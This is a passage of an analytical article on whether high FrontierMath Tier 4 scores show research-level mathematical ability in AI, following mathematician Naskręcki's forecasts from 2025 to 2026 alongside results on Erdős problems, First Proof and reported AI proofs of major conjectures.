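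His expectation came true for Tier 4 as a whole within about six months, when OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98%. That corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems left after the June revision, so the model very probably solved Naskręcki's problem, unless Epoch had removed it.

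## Does a high score show research-level ability?

In August 2025, Naskręcki said an AI model would have to answer most of the Tier 4 problems correctly before he would call it "a truly good mathematician". GPT-6 Astra met that condition in September 2026, almost a year before the earliest date he had expected. Its score is strong evidence that it can solve research-level problems that someone else has posed and solved. But Naskręcki had also said that AI could not create new concepts, and FrontierMath cannot test this ability.

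### His view in 2025

Naskręcki was most dismissive in the university press release of 29 July 2025, where he compared AI to a calculator. According to Research in Poland, he took the low scores to mean that AI can perform complex calculations but "does not understand deep mathematics". The same summer, he gave Epoch more detailed and more favorable impressions of Grok 4.

Grok 4's use of the mathematical literature impressed him most. He asked it how to compute the étale cohomology of curves, a standard but technical tool in his field. It drew all the relevant steps from published sources, and he thought the result would be a great starting point for a newcomer. It also pieced together an involved calculation about the torus and organized the literature on the much more elaborate task of finding the structure of the solutions on an elliptic curve over a function field. Epoch AI quotes him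 as saying it might become his "go-to model for first search in the field".

He thought much less of Grok 4's proofs. It tended to give very short answers, and its reasoning had gaps even when he pressed for a justification. Some of its proofs looked convincing but were wrong, which can waste a lot of a mathematician's time. On very difficult problems, it started searches in many directions with "no clear policy or strategizing". He and Panova found it about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, but not good enough at proofs for research.

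In the August interview, when models had solved four of the 50 Tier 4 problems, Naskręcki said he expected AI to saturate the benchmark "in just two to three years", according to Science in Poland. He called AI brilliant at combining existing knowledge but said "it cannot create new concepts". He also said no current model would work out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If models solved all the problems, he said, mathematicians would be left to invent "new, crazy mathematical ideas". So a model could be a truly good mathematician in his sense and still lack originality.

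His *Nature Physics* commentary with Ono followed in October 2025. According to Adam Mickiewicz University's summary, it covers automating proofs and how AI can support mathematicians' creativity, and it stresses the mathematical community's role in deciding how to use the technology responsibly.

### How the forecast turned out

Tier 4 scores rose much faster than Naskręcki had predicted:

| Date | Model | Private problems solved | Score |
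|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 (version 2) | 97.6% |

The record before GPT-5.2 Pro was 19%, according to Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Naskręcki's forecast pointed to a date between August 2027 and August 2028, so he correctly predicted the direction of progress but underestimated its speed.

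Ono had been even more cautious. In *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, an Epoch AI interview filmed at the Berkeley symposium, he said he hoped scores on the new problems would stay at zero for quite some time, though he doubted they would still be zero in 2030. Scores rose above zero within two months.

The last row of the table is not strictly comparable with the others, because Epoch revised the benchmark in June 2026. But the revision cannot explain the whole increase. Even if all 18 problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved had stayed in the benchmark, and it had also earned a point for each of the 12 problems Epoch corrected, it would have solved 30 of 41 (73%), ten fewer than GPT-6 Astra.

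### His view in 2026

Naskręcki gave a talk at the Center for Theoretical Physics in Warsaw on 4 February 2026. According to the abstract, models have overcome "successive barriers in advanced deduction", but some techniques "still fail completely" in certain types of reasoning. AI Safety Poland printed the same abstract for his talk on 28 May. GPT-5.4 had solved his problem between the two talks, so the reused abstract is weak evidence of what he thought by May.

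Naskręcki's slides for his talk of 8 June, *Will AI replace our minds?* (2026), are a better guide. They list combining known techniques and searching through many variants as AI's strengths. They put novelty and depth under "no guarantee", because a model cannot reliably judge whether its own proposal is new, important and correct. In August 2025 he had made the stronger claim that AI could not create new concepts, but in the slides he claims only that nobody can count on it to do so.

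Three months later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of the seven Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. In Nauka w Polsce's *Karpacz/ Ekspert o rozwiązaniu problemu Naviera-Stokesa* (2026), Naskręcki called the solution an absolute breakthrough and said that mathematicians now had a tool that could solve the hardest problems they could imagine, but that their own role was far from over.

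A few days later he said that the tool was "catching up with us in thinking". That interview, Nauka w Polsce's *Dr Naskręcki* (2026), also reports that about a year earlier he had bet colleagues that the Navier–Stokes problem would be solved around July 2026. He must have made the bet within weeks of saying that AI could not create new concepts. The bet is consistent with that statement if he thought existing ideas would be enough, or if he expected people to supply the new ones. He did describe the result as a victory for humans working with machines. Some of the mathematicians working on the problem had used OpenAI's models, and he mentioned speculation that their ideas had ended up in the training of the model that solved it.

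He said the solution took more than 80 hours of work by 10,000 AI agents, and that the training alone cost $15 million. He compared the effort to the Moon landing. A Tier 4 run is limited to one million tokens, so a benchmark score is weak evidence of what a company can achieve with a budget of that size.

By then, his main worry had shifted from what AI could solve to what people would understand. In a talk on 16 September, reported in WP Tech's *Sztuczna inteligencja a matematycy. Czy grozi nam ponura przyszłość?* (2026), he described a very pessimistic scenario in which AI systems solve problems, publish the proofs and review them by themselves. People could no longer follow the intermediate steps, and perhaps nobody would notice when the results became wrong.

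Checking the proofs in Lean would remove part of this danger, because Lean can check a proof that no one understands. But someone still has to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one. In his 2026 Hanoi lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, Naskręcki warns that a green checkmark "can still certify the wrong theorem".

### The Riemann hypothesis and new concepts

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how closely the distribution of prime numbers follows a known pattern. In his latest known statement, of 24 November, Naskręcki said that Lean had verified the proof and that it was correct but very hard to understand. Nauka w Polsce's *Badacz o dowodzie na hipotezę Riemanna* (2026) reports that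 he expected AI to take part in more and more discoveries, and probably to make some entirely by itself soon.

The proof doesn't contradict his literal statement in August 2025, which was about the models that existed then. There is no sign that any of them could have proved the hypothesis. Even in 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude failed at an earlier attempt, though it found a related new result.

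His broader claim, that AI cannot create new concepts, is harder to judge. He seems to have chosen the Riemann hypothesis as an example because he thought a proof would need new concepts. If it did, either Claude or Alpöge must have supplied them. If existing concepts were enough, the proof is little evidence of whether AI can create new ones. Nobody can yet tell which of these happened because, as he said, mathematicians still lack a deep understanding of the ideas in the proof.

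Naskręcki has published an interactive map of the Lean code that places related definitions and lemmas near one another, so readers can find every part that deals with one aspect of the proof. In a comment, he compared reading it to looking at alien species.

Other results from 2026 give some evidence against the broader claim. Nature (2026) describes how Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196 on a list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a strategy that surprised specialists.

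But a surprising strategy is not necessarily a new concept. When Évariste Galois worked out which polynomial equations have solutions in terms of roots, he introduced what is now called a group, which mathematicians went on to use in almost every branch of the subject. Nobody can tell within a few months whether an idea in an AI-generated proof will become as widely used. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method. Experts can take a long time to distinguish such solutions from ones that introduce a new concept.

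### What the faulty problems did to the scores

The June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's changelog gives only totals, so some corrections may have changed only wording that did not affect the answer.

These errors cast more doubt on the early low scores than on the later high ones, because a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer when the answer on file is wrong, but it will almost never get credit for an incorrect one. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems and gave several models credit for answers it had marked wrong.

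However, the errors were not the main reason for the low scores in 2025. Even if all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had been private and impossible to get right, o4-mini would have solved only 3 of the other 29, or about 10%.

GPT-6 Astra's score is also evidence that version 2 has far fewer errors. The model's answers matched Epoch's on 40 of 41 problems, and such matches are hard to explain unless both answers are right.

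A correct answer can come with a weak argument. Ono reviewed GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to his own Tier 4 problem and liked it overall, but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigor. Dan Romik, another number theorist whose problem the model solved, was impressed. In his June slides, Naskręcki shows why rigor matters even when a pattern looks certain, using the formula n² + n + 41. It gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1681 = 41 × 41.

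### Problems that nobody had solved

FrontierMath Erdős removes the doubt about rigor because it requires proofs that pass Lean's checks. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose the benchmark's 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models settled none.

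Adamczewski and Bloom raised GPT-6 Astra's total to five by using larger budgets and repeated attempts, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the five was a problem that Erdős posed in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 have this property, as in the set 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also has it, but its largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 22%. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as you like.

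GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% on Bloom's problems is closer to evidence for research-level ability than against it. Mathematicians had already solved every Tier 4 problem, since the problem writers had to supply the answers, but nobody had solved any of Bloom's. He picked them only after AI had solved a number of other Erdős problems, and he required that a solution, if it came from a human, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra produced two publishable results for about $20,000. Its score probably also understates its mathematical ability, since a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

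First Proof is the most direct check on whether models can also write proofs at the level of Tier 4. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees graded the proofs without knowing who had produced them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, though no single system necessarily solved all seven. The result suggests that high FrontierMath scores reflect more than skill at finding numbers.

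### Asking questions and answering them

Ono's objection would apply even if a model solved every problem on all these lists. In his Epoch AI interview, he said that mathematicians would never be obsolete because AI "doesn't know how to generate good questions". He meant questions that drive a theory, not the follow-up questions that chatbots suggest, and he thought that few people can ask them. A mathematician trying to solve a very hard problem might ask thirty intermediate questions over 20 or 30 years, each intended to clarify the main one a little.

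When it assessed Grok 4, Epoch similarly acknowledged that it had no way to measure whether a model can make interesting conjectures, generalize known results or apply a technique from one field to a seemingly unrelated one. Adamczewski and Bloom say the same of their own benchmark and quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them.

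But Litt's remark also supports the best argument that a high score does show research-level ability. A model that solves a hard problem unaided has to find the lemmas by itself. Nobody gave GPT-5.4 the seven steps of Naskręcki's solution, so in its successful run the model had to work out which smaller questions to ask first. Ono describes the same kind of intermediate questions on a larger scale. Human mathematicians also spend much of their careers on problems that others have posed, and that work counts as research. Some mathematicians already treat AI's contribution as research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

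This argument seems right about problem-solving, which is a large part of research. It is weaker as a defense of Tier 4 as a complete test of research ability, because the format gives the solver information that a researcher doesn't have: the problem has an exact answer, someone has found it, and a short program can return it within 30 seconds. A researcher often doesn't know whether a question has a useful answer, and may work on it for months before finding out that a different question was needed.

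There is already one small piece of evidence that models can go beyond the question they were given. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but its attempt produced a new result, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct" of the request. The result built on earlier work by mathematicians, so it falls well short of the theory-driving questions Ono had in mind.
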